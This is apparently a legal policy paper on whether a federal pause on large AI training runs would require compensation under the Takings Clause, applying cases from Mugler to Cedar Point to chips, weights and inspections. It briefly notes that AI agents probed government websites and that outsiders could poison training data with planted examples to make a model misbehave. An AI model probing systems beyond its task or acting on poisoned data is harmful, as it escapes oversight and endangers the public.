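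The decision gives a banned industry only limited help. In 1987 the Court upheld a similar Pennsylvania law, 5 to 4, partly because the mining companies had not shown that it made their business unprofitable. Holmes himself saw no conflict between his decision and the alcohol cases. In *Clarke v. Haberle Crystal Springs Brewing Co.* (1930), a tax dispute that arose from Prohibition, he thought it plain that owners could not demand compensation when the Constitution itself had ended their business as harmful.

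*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) is a more serious threat to a moratorium. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots near Charleston, planning to build houses on them. Two years later, South Carolina banned new houses that close to the sea to protect the beach and the people living behind it. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless and ordered the state to pay Lucas more than $1.2 million. The state's highest court reversed, relying on *Mugler* and similar cases.

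The US Supreme Court sided with Lucas. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a regulation that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is a taking, however good the reason for it. The government avoids payment only if property or nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do. Scalia did not trust the distinction between preventing a harm and securing a benefit, since a legislature can describe almost any rule either way. South Carolina eventually bought the lots from Lucas and then sold them for development, which made its concern for the beach seem less urgent.

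If this rule covered everything an AI company owns, the government could not defend a total loss merely by showing that Congress had reasonably feared a catastrophe. It would have to show that training an advanced model was already unlawful under older rules, such as nuisance law, which lets neighbors stop activities that endanger them. No court has held that, and the argument would be hard to make about a training run that had not yet hurt anyone.

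### Why chips are different from land

Scalia limited the rule in the same opinion. He wrote that owners of personal property, meaning property other than land, should know that a new regulation might make it worthless, because states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commercial dealings. He thought landowners had never accepted that risk.

He cited *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which traders in Native American artifacts challenged a federal ban on selling eagle feathers. The ban covered even objects made before the birds had any legal protection. The traders could still keep the objects, give them away or charge visitors to see them. The Court found no taking and observed that the loss of future profits was weak support for a takings claim.

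Chips are personal property, so under Scalia's remark their owners could lose the chips' entire value without an automatic right to payment. The remark probably covers model weights too, but trade secrets raise separate problems if the government demands to see them or destroys them.

*Lucas* does apply to data centers, because they are land and buildings. But a company could still use a data center during the Sanders-Casar pause to run models it had already released, train smaller ones or rent out computing power, so it would be very unlikely to prove that the property had no economic use left. A half-finished building designed for one enormous training run might lose most of its value, but a claim under *Lucas* requires the loss of all of it.

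The companies would have several answers to Scalia's remark. It does not bind later judges, because he did not need it to decide a case about beachfront lots. He also qualified it, saying it applied "at least" if the property's only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. That describes whisky or an eagle-feather headdress much better than a chip, which a developer buys to use. And liquor sellers had lived with heavy regulation for generations, while Congress has left AI developers mostly alone.

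The last of these arguments is weaker than it was a few years ago, since public calls for a pause date from 2023 and companies have kept buying chips. The exception for equipment that owners use is more promising, but it would only mean that Scalia's remark doesn't apply to them. They would still have to show a total loss or win under the *Penn Central* test, the balancing test for most regulatory takings, which the next section explains. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress ordered single-hull tankers and barges out of service over a period of years. Maritrans, a shipping company, brought a takings claim over barges it used to carry oil, but a federal appeals court rejected it in 2003, partly because the barges had kept most of their value.

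### Without a war, a proven danger or an end date

The gold mine case would support a peacetime moratorium less securely than the moratorium's advocates might hope. Burton's opinion refers repeatedly to wartime conditions, and a judge could easily limit it to a country fully mobilized for war. Government lawyers would do better to rely on *Mugler*, which upheld a permanent ban in peacetime. Kansas was using a state's general power to protect public health and safety, which Congress does not have. But Brandeis wrote in *Hamilton* that when Congress uses a power the Constitution does give it, the Fifth Amendment limits it no more strictly in this respect than the Fourteenth limits a state. He was discussing the war power, but several of the cases he cited concerned the commerce power. The feather case also upheld a federal ban in peacetime.

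*Mugler* fits an AI pause better than it would have fitted the gold mine closures, because nobody thought gold mining endangered the public. Congress therefore has reason to be careful about how it explains a moratorium. Citing the danger of large training runs would put it in the position of Kansas, while citing a need for the electricity, engineers or chips elsewhere would put it in the position of the War Production Board, without a war to justify the moratorium.

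A more difficult objection is that the danger is uncertain. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, while Kansans in 1880 had often seen drunkenness. But the Court has tolerated a good deal of uncertainty. It upheld L-208 even though officials had received good evidence that few miners would move. In *Goldblatt v. Town of Hempstead* (1962), it let a Long Island town stop a company from digging in a sand and gravel pit the company had worked since the 1920s. There was little evidence about how dangerous the pit was, but the Court presumed that the ban was reasonable and left the company to prove otherwise.

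Still, the companies could reasonably argue that an uncompensated pause is unfair. The Court said in 1960 that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government from making a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear. If the danger is real but unlikely, a pause would insure everyone at the expense of a few companies. The government would reply that those companies created the risk. The strength of that reply depends on the evidence that large training runs are dangerous. This summer's break-ins provide some, but the reply would be weak if Congress were only guessing.

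The lack of an end date would hurt the government's case least. The Kansas ban was meant to be permanent, and L-208 had no expiry date when the Board issued it. The ban in *Hamilton* would end only when the president proclaimed that demobilization was over, and he had not done so. The distillers argued that the emergency had passed because the fighting had stopped more than a year earlier. The Court replied that it would need "a clear case" before declaring that such a law had lapsed. It pointed out that the Senate had not ratified the peace treaty and that the government was still running the railroads.

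Burton stressed, however, that the gold mine restrictions were temporary, and a long pause could do more damage to an AI company than L-208 did to a mine. MacBoyle's gold was still in the ground in 1945, but chips that sat idle for 33 months would be well behind the newest ones, and a half-trained model might not be worth finishing. The companies could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, which the mine owners could not do with a gold mine.

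## The Lake Tahoe building moratorium and compensation for projects halted midway

From August 1981 to April 1984, a planning agency stopped nearly all new building on the most sensitive land around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border. The landowners' lawsuit led to the Supreme Court's main decision on when a temporary ban becomes a taking. A pause on AI development would raise the same question, because it would stop companies partway through expensive projects and might let them resume later.

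### Thirty-two months at Lake Tahoe

Lake Tahoe is unusually clear because few nutrients reach the water to feed algae. Runoff from roads, roofs and driveways was changing that by washing soil into the lake. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the trial judge heard estimates that if the lake turned green, it might take more than 700 years to recover. In 1980 California and Nevada, with Congress's approval, gave the agency 18 months to set environmental standards and another year to write a new land-use plan. The agency soon realized that it would miss these deadlines, so it barred new houses on much of the high-risk land from August 24, 1981, until the plan was ready. Two years later the plan was still unfinished, and the agency stopped reviewing all projects for another eight months.

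About 400 owners of vacant lots sued, along with an association representing some 2,000 owners. They relied on the rule from *Lucas*, the South Carolina beachfront case, that a regulation is a taking if it leaves land with no economic use. They argued that the moratorium met this test because it denied them all use of their land for 32 months. The trial judge agreed. But he also found that they would lose under the ordinary balancing test, because owners in the area waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, and no plaintiff had offered evidence of a specific loss. The owners never appealed that finding, so the Supreme Court had to decide only whether a total but temporary ban is automatically a taking.

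The Court ruled 6 to 3 that a temporary ban on building does not automatically require compensation. Justice Stevens wrote that an owner's property includes all the years it will last. He called it circular to treat the period of the ban as separate property and then say the ban took all of it, and said this reasoning would turn every delay into a total loss. He added that land recovers its value as soon as the ban ends. He also worried that automatic compensation would make governments pay for ordinary delays in issuing building permits, and would lead planners to rush their work or stop using moratoria. Without moratoria, landowners would hurry to build before new rules took effect.

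Stevens left open the possibility that a temporary ban could require compensation. He wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", and that the Tahoe owners might have had a good claim under the balancing test if they had pursued it.

Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas. He counted the ban on building as lasting almost six years, because a court order had blocked the 1984 plan until 1987. If the government had leased the lots for that long, it would have had to pay rent. He also thought the word "temporary" meant little, since the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years. Thomas added that a promise of future value was "cold comfort" to people who wanted to live in their houses. He would have considered that value only when deciding how much the government owed.

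Most of Stevens's reasoning applies well to an AI pause. The Sanders-Casar pause would last until a new regulator had written safety rules, much as the Tahoe ban lasted until the agency had a plan, and companies that expected new limits would have the same reason to hurry. But his point that property recovers its value when a ban ends does not fit chips. At the U.S. Supreme Court argument, one justice supposed that a year's ban might cut the value of land by 5 or 10 percent. A leading AI chip can lose much more than that in a year, and it doesn't regain the value.

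### Payment after a temporary taking

If a court found that a pause was a taking, Congress would owe compensation for the time the pause was in force, even if it later repealed it. The U.S. Supreme Court set that rule in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). The church owned Lutherglen, a canyon camp it used for retreats and for disabled children. A forest fire stripped the hills above the camp in 1977, and a flood destroyed its buildings the following February. In January 1979 the county banned all construction in the flood zone, effective immediately. The church sued for compensation about a month later.

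California's courts refused to consider compensation. Under state law at the time, an owner could ask a judge to strike down a rule that went too far, but could not recover anything for the years before the judge did so. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach 6 to 3. Once a court finds a taking, the government may amend the rule, withdraw it or buy the property, but it must still pay for the period in which the owner lost all use of the land.

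The justices sent the case back without deciding whether the county had taken anything. The California Court of Appeal then held that the county had not, partly because the ban protected people from floods. The church had established an important principle but got no compensation for the ban. The same could happen to an AI company, because *First English* only helps an owner who has already proved a taking.

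### The *Penn Central* test and a $10 billion example

Since *Tahoe-Sierra* rules out automatic compensation for most temporary bans, a developer whose project was halted would have to win under the *Penn Central* test. The test is named after the railroad company that owned Grand Central Terminal in New York and wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it. The city refused because the station was a protected landmark, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city in 1978, 6 to 3. The station could still earn a reasonable return, and the company could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

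The Court named three factors for judges to weigh: how much money the owner loses, how far the rule upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. It gave no formula for combining them. Justice Thomas complained in 2021 that the test is so vague that courts can reach opposite results on the same facts.

A hypothetical shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a developer owns $6 billion of chips, $2 billion of data center buildings and a half-trained model worth $2 billion. Congress then stops all large training runs for 18 months. The pause costs the developer $2.4 billion in chip value, and by the time it ends, better methods have made the unfinished model obsolete.

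| Asset | Value before | Loss from the pause | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $6.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 40% |
| Buildings | $2.0 billion | None | 0% |
| Unfinished model | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 100% |
| Total | $10.0 billion | $4.4 billion | 44% |

The firm would say that it had lost an entire $2 billion asset, while the government would use the same figures to say that the firm had lost less than half of its property.

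### Which property counts as the whole

The main guide to choosing between 44 and 100 percent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017). Four siblings owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River. Their parents had bought the lots separately and put one in the name of the family's plumbing company. Neither lot had a full acre of buildable land, so once the siblings owned both, state rules stopped them from selling or developing the lots separately. They had wanted to sell the empty lot to pay for moving a cabin on the other one.

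The government's appraiser valued the property at $771,000 as two building sites and $698,300 as one, a loss of about 9 percent. The siblings wanted the Court to look only at the empty lot. Their appraiser valued it at $40,000 if nobody could build on it, and the government's figures imply that it would otherwise have been worth about $398,000, a loss of about 90 percent.

Justice Kennedy, writing for five justices, told judges to consider how the law already divides the property, its physical characteristics, and whether the restricted part adds value to the rest. The two lots were worth far more together than apart, so he treated them as one and found no taking. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with two others, was not troubled by the result but would have used the boundaries that state law draws, except in unusual cases.

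Nobody knows exactly how *Murr* applies to a computer project, but the government could make a good argument from it that a developer's chips and half-trained model are one property. The developer buys chips to train models, and a half-trained model is useless without chips to finish it. Like the siblings' lots, the chips and the model are worth more together. In *Penn Central*, the Court also refused to treat the air above the station as a separate property that the city had taken completely.

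The developer would reply that a model is much easier to separate from a data center than airspace is from the building under it, because the developer could sell the model and keep the chips, or do the reverse. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that companies protect their weights mainly as trade secrets, a distinct kind of property. Under Roberts's approach, that could be enough to make the model a separate asset. Musser, a law student, also warns that courts have decided very few cases on takings of trade secrets, so neither side could be confident.

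A court would probably count the whole project, because the firm built its parts to work together. That would weaken a developer's claim for compensation more if it owned its data centers than if it rented them. If a startup rented all its computing, the unfinished model might be almost everything it owned, and the same pause could cost it nearly 100 percent of its property's value whether the court counted the model alone or the whole project. Larger companies might be tempted to move each model into a separate subsidiary before a pause began. Kennedy gave the risk that owners would redraw lot lines for a similar purpose as one reason not to rely on those lines.

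The government might also go too far, by measuring the loss against the value of the firm's parent corporation. If the parent were worth $200 billion, a $4.4 billion loss would be only 2.2 percent of its value. New York's highest court took a similar approach in *Penn Central* when it considered the railroad's income from nearby hotels and offices. In *Lucas*, Scalia later called that approach extreme and unsupportable.

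### How large a loss courts require

There is no official minimum loss for a taking, but owners seldom win unless they have lost much more than half of their property's value. In 2018 a company in Carson, California, claimed that the city's rent control had cost it $5.7 million on a mobile home park it had bought for $23 million. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, reports that the Ninth Circuit found this loss of under 25 percent too small and pointed to earlier rulings that found no taking after losses of 75 to 92.5 percent. The higher figure matches *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), in which a Los Angeles ordinance closed a brickyard and cut the land's value from about $800,000 to $60,000. Midpage, a legal research site, notes in its summary of *Colony Cove Properties v. City of Carson* (2018) that the court also cited a federal case for the point that judges rarely find a taking when the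 loss is below 50 percent.

That federal case, the Federal Circuit's *CCA Associates v. US* (2011), is especially relevant because Congress itself imposed the temporary restriction. The government had encouraged developers to build cheap rental housing by offering 40-year mortgages on good terms. Owners could pay these off after 20 years and then charge market rents. When many became eligible to do so, Congress feared a housing shortage and limited that right. It restored the right in 1996, according to Justia's *CCA Assocs. v. United States* (2011). The Federal Circuit put the owner's loss at 18 percent and held that this was too small to support the owner's claim.

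At 44 percent, the developer in the example would have a weak but not hopeless case on this factor. Its best response would be to challenge how courts measure temporary losses. Comparing a few years of lost income with a building's value over its whole life makes almost any temporary loss look small. In 2003 the same court measured other apartment owners' losses under the same laws by their return on investment, which had fallen by 96 percent, and ruled for them. *Federal Circuit's Economic Failings Undo the Penn Central Test*, an article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, criticizes the later lifetime comparison as a misuse of *Tahoe-Sierra* and of valuation techniques meant for real estate.

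Chips make this criticism more persuasive. An apartment building can stand for a century, so a five-year restriction affects a small part of its life. If a chip is useful for five years, an 18-month pause covers 30 percent of its life, and probably the most valuable 30 percent. Still, a judge would want to know how much of the $2.4 billion the pause had caused. Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, so the firm would have to show what it could have earned from training but not from anything else.

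### What the companies had reason to expect

Courts ask what a reasonable investor would have expected when spending the money. This counted against the Tahoe owners. Their trial judge found that they had had plenty of time to build and that nearly everyone in the area knew by the late 1970s that "a crackdown on development was in the works". In *Murr*, Kennedy likewise thought it mattered whether an owner's land was likely to be regulated in the future.

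A company that ordered chips in November 2026 would struggle to claim that a pause took it by surprise, because AI companies have had plenty of warning. The September release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop or halt development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after agents probed government websites. The companies also knew about the bills in Congress and the public calls for a pause since 2023.

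The pledges are weaker evidence than the sponsors suggest, however. Each company promised to stop its own work for as long as it judged necessary, and none agreed to an industry-wide ban that only the government could end. Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026 so that it would not have to pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's pauses also show that companies expected to resume. A pending bill is also much weaker evidence than an existing law. Willamette Law Online's *MHC Financing LP v. City of San Rafael* (2013) summarizes a 2013 Ninth Circuit ruling against another mobile home park owner, who alleged a 75 percent loss of income. The court rejected the claim because the owner had bought the park under rent control and could not expect the rules to disappear. By contrast, no federal limit on training existed when the AI companies built their data centers,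 and most bills never pass.

The companies could also say that the government told them to invest. President Trump hosted OpenAI and its partners at the White House in January 2025 when they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. That July he published an action plan for winning the AI race and ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers. Congress also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. The Army Corps of Engineers once let a developer turn a Hawaiian pond into a private marina, then tried to open the marina to the public. In *Kaiser Aetna v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the government would have to pay to do so, and said that officials' consent could help create expectations that the law protects.

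That case helps the companies somewhat, but it also concerned physical access to the marina, which courts treat more strictly. The government did not promise in any of these acts that training would stay legal. A president cannot bind a later Congress by encouraging an industry, and a tax break for buying machines does not guarantee the right to use them in a particular way. This factor would probably favor the government for purchases made since the summer of 2026. It could go either way for chips ordered in 2024 or 2025, when the federal government was mostly urging companies to build faster.

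### The character of a pause

Under the last factor, courts are more likely to find a taking when the government physically invades property than when it regulates for the common good. The *Penn Central* opinion contrasts two older cases. In the first, military planes flew so low over a chicken farm that it had to close, and the Court found a taking because the government was using the owner's airspace. In the second, *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down ornamental cedars that carried a disease deadly to apple trees. The state paid for the felling but not for the lost trees. The Court unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that a state may sacrifice one kind of property to save another that matters more to the public.

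A pause looks more like the cedar case, because the government would not use the chips or the model. It would also apply to everyone above the threshold and be meant for safety. But the companies could point out that the Tahoe ban covered hundreds of lots and benefited their owners by protecting the lake that had drawn them there, while a compute threshold might affect only a handful of firms and bring them no comparable benefit. If judges accepted the fairness argument in the previous section, this factor could support compensation.

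The government would probably defeat the claim in the example if a court weighed all three factors together. A 44 percent loss is below what courts usually require, the firm had some warning, and the law would serve a public purpose without seizing anything. The firm would have a much better chance if the court considered the model alone, or if the pause continued for several more years.

### Training runs already under way

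A company partway through a training run would probably argue that it had a right to finish. State courts protect builders in a similar position through the doctrine of vested rights, which usually lets an owner who has a valid permit and has spent a lot of money relying on it complete the project under the old rules. The 1980 Tahoe agreement temporarily banned some kinds of development but exempted rights that had already vested. Zoning laws normally let existing businesses continue for the same reason.

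Spending money on a project does not protect it from a new law if the developer lacks the necessary permit. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a developer had spent more than $2 million preparing land on the California coast before a new coastal law took effect. It had graded the site and installed drains, but it had no building permits. The California Supreme Court held that it had to follow the new law.

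No federal agency issues permits for training runs, so an AI company could not show that officials had approved its project. It could fairly answer that it needed no approval because training was legal. But vested rights come mostly from state law, which does not bind Congress. The Supreme Court has also let governments close businesses that were already operating, including the Los Angeles brickyard and a livery stable in Little Rock. The company therefore has no constitutional right to finish a run it has started. The money it had already spent would matter mainly as evidence under *Penn Central*.

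### Drafting choices that reduce claims

Congress could greatly reduce the companies' losses by setting a fixed end date for the pause. If the chips in the example lost value at a steady rate, a 120-day freeze would cost about $530 million, or only about 5 percent of the firm's assets, instead of $2.4 billion, and the model might still be worth finishing. A short freeze would also avoid the "special skepticism" that Stevens suggested for bans of more than a year.

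The Tahoe ban had no fixed end date, and the trial judge held this against the agency, but the Supreme Court still refused to order automatic payment. The opinion lists state laws that limit local building moratoria to periods ranging from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan. It also cites lower court decisions that required no compensation for moratoria of 18 months, two years and 30 months. These rulings would help defend a longer AI pause, but they all involved land. If Congress kept renewing a short freeze, it would gradually lose the benefit of the end date, and the Court deliberately left open how it would treat "rolling" moratoria.

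The Sanders-Casar bill would apparently let firms keep serving released models, which would also reduce the loss. If the firm in the example used its idle chips to answer customers' questions and earned $1.5 billion after costs, its loss would fall to $2.9 billion, or 29 percent.

A wind-down period is harder to design. Thirty days would be enough to finish the 29-day run described in the first section, so the company would not lose its model. But it would then have the kind of system the pause was meant to prevent, and other companies might start new runs as soon as they expected the bill to pass. Congress could limit the wind-down to runs that began before the bill's introduction and forbid companies to use or release the finished models until the pause ended. That would protect most of the investment, but it would not satisfy supporters of the pause who think the training itself is dangerous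 or who doubt that a company can keep a finished model secure.

Congress could also let companies apply for exceptions, for example to finish a model that the department judged safe. Wisconsin's rules in *Murr* allowed exceptions for unnecessary hardship. An exceptions process would help the government in court, because a court will generally not hear a claim that a regulation goes too far until the owner has asked for any relief the rules allow. But the department would have to answer promptly. If it had hired nobody to read the applications, a judge might well let a company sue without waiting for an answer.

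### Why a winning company gets money and not a restart

A company that won its takings case would normally be paid, but the moratorium would stay in force. The Supreme Court explained in *First English* that the Takings Clause requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, but does not forbid the taking. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Court added that judges generally should not block a government action as a taking if the owner can sue for compensation.

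Owners have had that option against the federal government since the Tucker Act of 1887. A company claiming more than $10,000 would sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, within six years. A judge would decide the case without a jury, and either side could appeal to the Federal Circuit. If the company won, the Treasury could normally pay from a standing fund for court judgments without a new vote by Congress. A company that wanted to resume training would have to rely on a different claim, such as free speech or vagueness, usually in an ordinary federal court.

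Congress should let AI companies keep seeking compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. If it closed that court to them without providing another way to get paid, they could ask a judge to stop the moratorium itself. Musser suggests that AI laws include their own procedure for compensation claims, such as arbitration, because a court would then be unlikely to strike down the whole statute.

Courts award the value of the property, or the value of its use during a temporary taking, plus interest. They usually exclude profits that the owner only hoped to make. The developer in the example could ask for up to $4.4 billion, but not for the much larger sum it expected to earn from the finished model. If five similar firms each won the full amount, taxpayers would owe $22 billion before interest.

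The company would also have to wait for a final ruling. The apartment owner in *CCA Associates* sued in 1997. The Court of Federal Claims' *CCA Associates v. United States* recounts that in 2007 the trial court ordered the government to pay, but the Federal Circuit vacated the trial court's takings analysis. The owner won again in the trial court, then lost its takings claim in November 2011, 14 years after suing.

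## Pesticide data, banned gun parts and orders to disclose or destroy a model

A pause would let AI companies keep their chips and model weights, but the Sanders-Casar bill would also affect that property more directly. Scripps News reports that a company that wanted a federal charter would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, and that one that broke the law could have to surrender its technology for destruction.

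Companies would have a stronger takings claim against orders to disclose or destroy a model than against a pause. Seizure and forced entry are physical takings, so the owner does not have to win under the *Penn Central* test. Publishing a trade secret also ends its secrecy permanently, whereas a halted company can resume training later.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Companies must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency before selling it, and they submit studies of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies. It sued because Congress had let the agency publish some of a company's data and use the data to judge a competitor's application.

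The eight justices who took part agreed that Monsanto's data were property. Justice Blackmun wrote that the right to keep others out is central to a trade secret, so the owner loses the property when the data are no longer secret. Whether the government had taken that property depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Before 1972 the statute gave no assurance of secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, and the agency would owe compensation if it disclosed or used data from those years. After 1978 applicants knew in advance how the agency would use their data, and the Court held that by submitting it they accepted those terms in return for the right to sell their products.

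Monsanto did not get an order blocking the law, because it could seek payment afterwards, first through arbitration and then under the Tucker Act. For the same reason, a court would probably refuse to block a law requiring an AI company to hand over its secrets.

In a footnote in *Monsanto*, the Court also explained that a company cannot claim a taking for customers it loses because published data reveal harmful side effects. It can claim only the loss of its advantage over competitors. So it would not be a taking for Congress to publish a finding that a model had helped testers design a pathogen, as long as the finding left out details that would help a rival build the same model.

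### A cigarette recipe and the case against forced disclosure

Massachusetts tested the limits of *Monsanto* with a 1996 law that required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand, in order of quantity. State officials could publish the lists if they thought this might protect public health. The companies had spent heavily on their recipes and kept them secret even from most of their employees. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, struck down the requirement.

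Musser recounts that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publishing a recipe destroyed the whole property and so automatically required payment. The other thought this automatic rule applied only to land, but found a taking under *Penn Central*. Massachusetts argued that the companies had accepted disclosure by choosing to sell cigarettes there, but the argument failed because the state offered them only permission to keep selling a legal product.

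According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. He still expects AI companies to bring more such claims because they have few other ways to protect their work. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover some specific inventions, but much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing and practical know-how. Even limited disclosure can help an outsider. For example, someone who knows how a company collects its data can plant a few manipulated examples online that make the next model misbehave.

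Musser proposes four ways to reduce the risk:

- Legislators should stop treating disclosure as the default remedy and sometimes set performance standards instead, which a company can meet without revealing how.
- Where companies must submit information to get a license, the law should avoid promising permanent secrecy.
- The law should include a way to claim compensation, such as the arbitration in *Monsanto*.
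- Governments should prepare to defend disclosure rules in court as emergency or public health measures.

The advice about secrecy is the most doubtful. Musser acknowledges that some scholars think the government cannot make a company give up property rights in return for a license. The advice also suits a moratorium poorly, because supporters of a pause do not want anyone to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Congress could easily promise confidentiality, since it would have no reason to break the promise. If the government then gave the weights to a competitor, it would have to compensate the company. If hackers stole them from a government server, the company would probably have to sue for negligence, because a taking requires a loss that officials intended or that naturally resulted from their actions.

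A separate compensation procedure matters more for states than for Congress. Massachusetts lost *Philip Morris* partly because its law offered the companies no payment, whereas the Tucker Act already lets owners sue for compensation for federal takings.

### xAI's suit over its training data

Elon Musk's company xAI is now making a similar argument about AI. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data behind their public generative AI systems. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, when the developer collected them and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes the company as telling the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection.

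Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March to block the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The company had not identified a specific dataset or process that the summary would expose. The judge also said xAI could still sue for compensation if California later took a real secret, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. As the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes, he only denied emergency relief and did not finally uphold the law.

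xAI's position is awkward because, as LawAI notes, Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries. Competitors' willingness to comply does not prove that xAI has nothing to lose, but it makes the claim of ruin harder to believe. The law also asks for far less than a moratorium's inspectors might. It does not require companies to publish weights or source code, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports California in the case.

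The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The judges seemed skeptical of the company and mentioned their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that they had not ruled by November 28. If xAI wins on takings, the effect might be fairly narrow, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* suggests that a broad free speech ruling would threaten many more disclosure laws.

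In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain large price increases. The law lets officials publish trade secrets from those reports if they think the public interest requires it, though they had never done so. The court let the industry's trade association, PhRMA, bring its claim before any disclosure, but held that PhRMA had not shown that every such disclosure would be a taking.

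In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) complains that under this ruling a drug manufacturer can never reasonably expect its secrets to stay secret, because its industry is so highly regulated. PhRMA has an interest in making the ruling sound extreme, but if its reading is right, the ruling would help the government much more after AI companies had operated under federal charters for some years than at the start of a moratorium. xAI filed a brief in the case in March (Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

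### Handing over raisins, books and weights

If the government demanded a company's weights for itself, the company's best precedent would be a case about raisin growers. Under a 1930s program meant to keep prices up, growers had to give the government part of their crop without payment. The share was 47 percent in the 2002–03 season and 30 percent the next. Marvin and Laura Horne, California growers, refused, and the Agriculture Department demanded about $680,000 from them.

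In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight justices agreed that the program was a physical taking. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must for land. He accepted that the government could have limited how many raisins the Hornes sold, with the same effect on their income. That would have been a regulation rather than a physical taking, he wrote, because the means matter under the Constitution as well as the result. A pause on training resembles the sales limit, while an order to deliver model weights to a federal agency resembles the demand for raisins.

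The government would rely on *Monsanto* and argue that delivering the weights was a condition of a license to sell AI. Roberts rejected a similar argument in *Horne* because he did not consider selling produce a special benefit that the government could withhold. He distinguished *Monsanto* by writing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Courts would probably treat advanced AI as closer to the pesticides, at least if Congress had documented the danger.

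Weights differ from raisins because the government can take a copy and leave the company with the original. Federal law required publishers to send two copies of each book to the Library of Congress, and the Copyright Office demanded hundreds of titles from Valancourt Books, a small publisher in Virginia. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit held that this was a taking under *Horne* because the publisher got nothing in return. But paper books cost money to print, while copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a judge might ask whether the company had lost any competitive advantage, as in *Monsanto*.

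Congress could avoid much of this dispute by having inspectors test models on the company's own machines. That would also be safer, since each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target.

### Inspectors in the data center

Inspections raise a different question because the government would take access to the property instead of the property itself. California used to let union organizers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a strawberry grower and a fruit packer challenged that rule. The Supreme Court ruled for them 6 to 3, holding that the state had taken their right to keep people out, even though the organizers came only on some days.

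Roberts, again writing for the majority, made an exception that would protect most AI inspections. The government may require access in return for a permit or license if the access is related to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. He wrote that health and safety inspections, such as those of pesticides, drugs and nuclear material, should usually pass this test. A charter that let officials check a data center's computing records would easily pass. Unlimited access to every employee and every unrelated project would be harder to defend.

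During the pause, however, nobody would have a charter, because the department that issues them would not be ready. The government could rely on another exception in *Cedar Point*, for searches that are reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they complied. A moratorium should therefore let a company challenge an inspection quickly, or require inspectors to get a warrant, with an exception for emergencies.

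Congress might prefer devices that monitor chips continuously. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a cable company's equipment on her building, even though it took up very little space. The Court distinguished this from requiring landlords to install and own equipment themselves, such as smoke detectors. Congress should therefore make AI companies buy and own the monitors.

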